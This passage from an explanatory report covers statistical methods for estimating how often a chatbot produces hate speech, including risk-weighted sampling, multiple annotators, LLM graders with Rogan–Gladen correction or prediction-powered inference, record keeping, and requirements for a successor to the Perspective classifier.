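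Pinterest samples each item with a probability that rises with its risk score and number of views, then corrects for that probability in the estimate. Violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples weighted by views alone. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) uses a related method to evaluate classifiers on rare categories with few labels.

Relying too heavily on the score to choose items widens the margin of error. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score narrowed the margin by 46%, but using its fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. With the fourth power, a low-scoring item has such a small chance of selection that if one is selected and turns out to be a violation, it counts for a huge number of others.

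### How many people should label each text

Annotators make mistakes too, and these matter most in the unflagged sample. If an annotator wrongly calls 1% of harmless texts hateful, 3,000 unflagged replies produce about 30 mistaken labels. Scaled up to 998,000 replies, these mistakes falsely add about 10,000 texts to the estimate of hateful texts the detector missed. At least two more people should therefore check every unflagged text that an annotator calls hateful. This takes little work, because there are few such texts.

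If three people each mislabel 2% of harmless texts independently, their majority vote mislabels about 0.1% of them. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to mislabel the same difficult texts. Pinterest compared several ways of labelling with the judgments of its policy experts. The table shows the results for one policy area, in percentage points relative to a single trained reviewer.

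| Who labels | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, majority vote | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
| Three language model calls, majority vote | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

Three reviewers did better than one on every measure. A majority vote of three model calls came close to a single reviewer, with fewer false positives but more misses. Pinterest does not say which policy this was, and the content included images and videos, so the figures may not apply to hateful chatbot replies.

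A majority vote also hides how divided the annotators were. Suppose all three call 1,200 of the 2,000 flagged replies hateful, two of them call another 300 hateful, and one calls another 200 hateful. Precision is 60% if hate requires unanimity, 75% by majority and 85% if one vote is enough. Publishing all three figures shows readers how much the result depends on borderline cases. Recording who gave each label also helps, because disagreement between people inside and outside the targeted group may reveal a problem with the policy rather than careless labelling.

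### When a grader can stand in for people

A grader can label far more text than people can, but it is itself a detector and makes errors. GPT-5 mini labelled the new texts in the HateBench replication. Its labels differed from the human labels on 6% of GPT-3.5's original texts and 29% of OPT's. In tests by Becker and colleagues, its F1 score ranged from 0.754 on texts about Asian people to 0.959 on texts about Christians. A single overall agreement figure is therefore not enough to justify replacing human labellers with a grader.

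Since people have to check the grader anyway, the developer could estimate the rate of hate from their labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when adding a grader with a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels. By their formula, if 1% of replies are hateful and the grader's recall is 0.87, the grader improves precision only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.6%. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

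Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources of labels differently. People label a random sample, and the grader labels both that sample and all the other replies. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

true rate = people's rate in the sample + weight × (grader's rate in all the other replies − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people call 3.6% of 2,000 sampled replies hateful. The grader flags 5.2% of the same replies and 5.0% of 100,000 other replies, so the sample seems to contain slightly more hate than usual. With a weight of 0.6, the developer subtracts 0.6 times that 0.2-point difference, which lowers the estimate from 3.6% to about 3.5%. A weight of 0 would ignore the grader, so a bad grader does little harm to the estimate if the developer chooses the weight well.

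Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. By their variance formula, when 3.5% of outputs are hateful and a grader has a recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 2%, adding the grader is about as good as doubling the number of human labels. When 0.1% of outputs are hateful and the false-positive rate is 1%, it is only as good as adding about 7% more labels. A grader therefore saves little human work on models that rarely produce hate speech, unless it produces almost no false positives.

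Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled sample to have the same rate of hate as the replies being measured. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that it becomes biased when the rates differ, while the Rogan–Gladen correction does not if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer labels a sample when 3.5% of replies are hateful, and the rate then falls to 0.5%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels and a weight of 1 would give an estimate of about 1%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would give the correct 0.5%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore better with fresh labels, and Rogan–Gladen is better for tracking one model between labelling rounds. Neither method makes it safe to reuse labels from a different model.

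### Keeping records

A rise in measured hate can come from the model, the detector, the annotators or chance. To tell these causes apart later, the developer needs a record of the prompts and replies, each reply's score and label, the sampling method, the threshold, the written policy, and the exact versions of the model, detector and grader. Pinterest stores most of this for every daily run. When its measured rate jumps, staff relabel the same sample and send the most influential items to experts before accepting the change as real.

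A small, fixed set of texts is also useful. If the detector's scores on those texts shift, the detector has changed, even if its provider hasn't announced a change.

For studies that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues' archive of 5.9 million scored texts can serve this purpose. It contains six scores for each text, and its sources include RealToxicityPrompts and HateCheck. The team collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The archive records the time of each query but no model version. It doesn't include the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets.

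A developer can run a new detector on the same texts and see where it disagrees with Perspective, or find the threshold at which it flags the same share of texts as Perspective does. This helps interpret older results, but agreement with Perspective doesn't prove that the detector is accurate. The archive does not include HateBench, and it cannot include unpublished replies from a developer's own model. A developer who still has access to Perspective can score those replies until the service closes.

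The same team proposes five technical requirements for a successor. The last column of the table lists suggested steps for developers until one exists.

| Requirement | What the successor should offer | What a developer can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version that others can cite | Run an open detector and keep a copy of its weights and prompt |
| Validity | A statement of what it measures and where that stops applying | Limit claims to the model and kinds of prompts in the sample |
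| Context | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Give the detector the prompt along with the reply |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Publish results for unanimous, majority and single votes |
| Languages | Separate results for each language | Label a sample in every language that users write in |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. They also propose five requirements for running the successor, including keeping it independent of the systems it evaluates.

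The team acknowledges that the context requirement conflicts with privacy, because a detector that considers the whole conversation needs more personal data. Developers face the same conflict in their own checks, since they can rescore old replies only if they have kept them, and those replies may repeat what users wrote in private. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping only the sampled conversations, removing names, and setting a deletion date, but nobody can repeat the measurement after that date.
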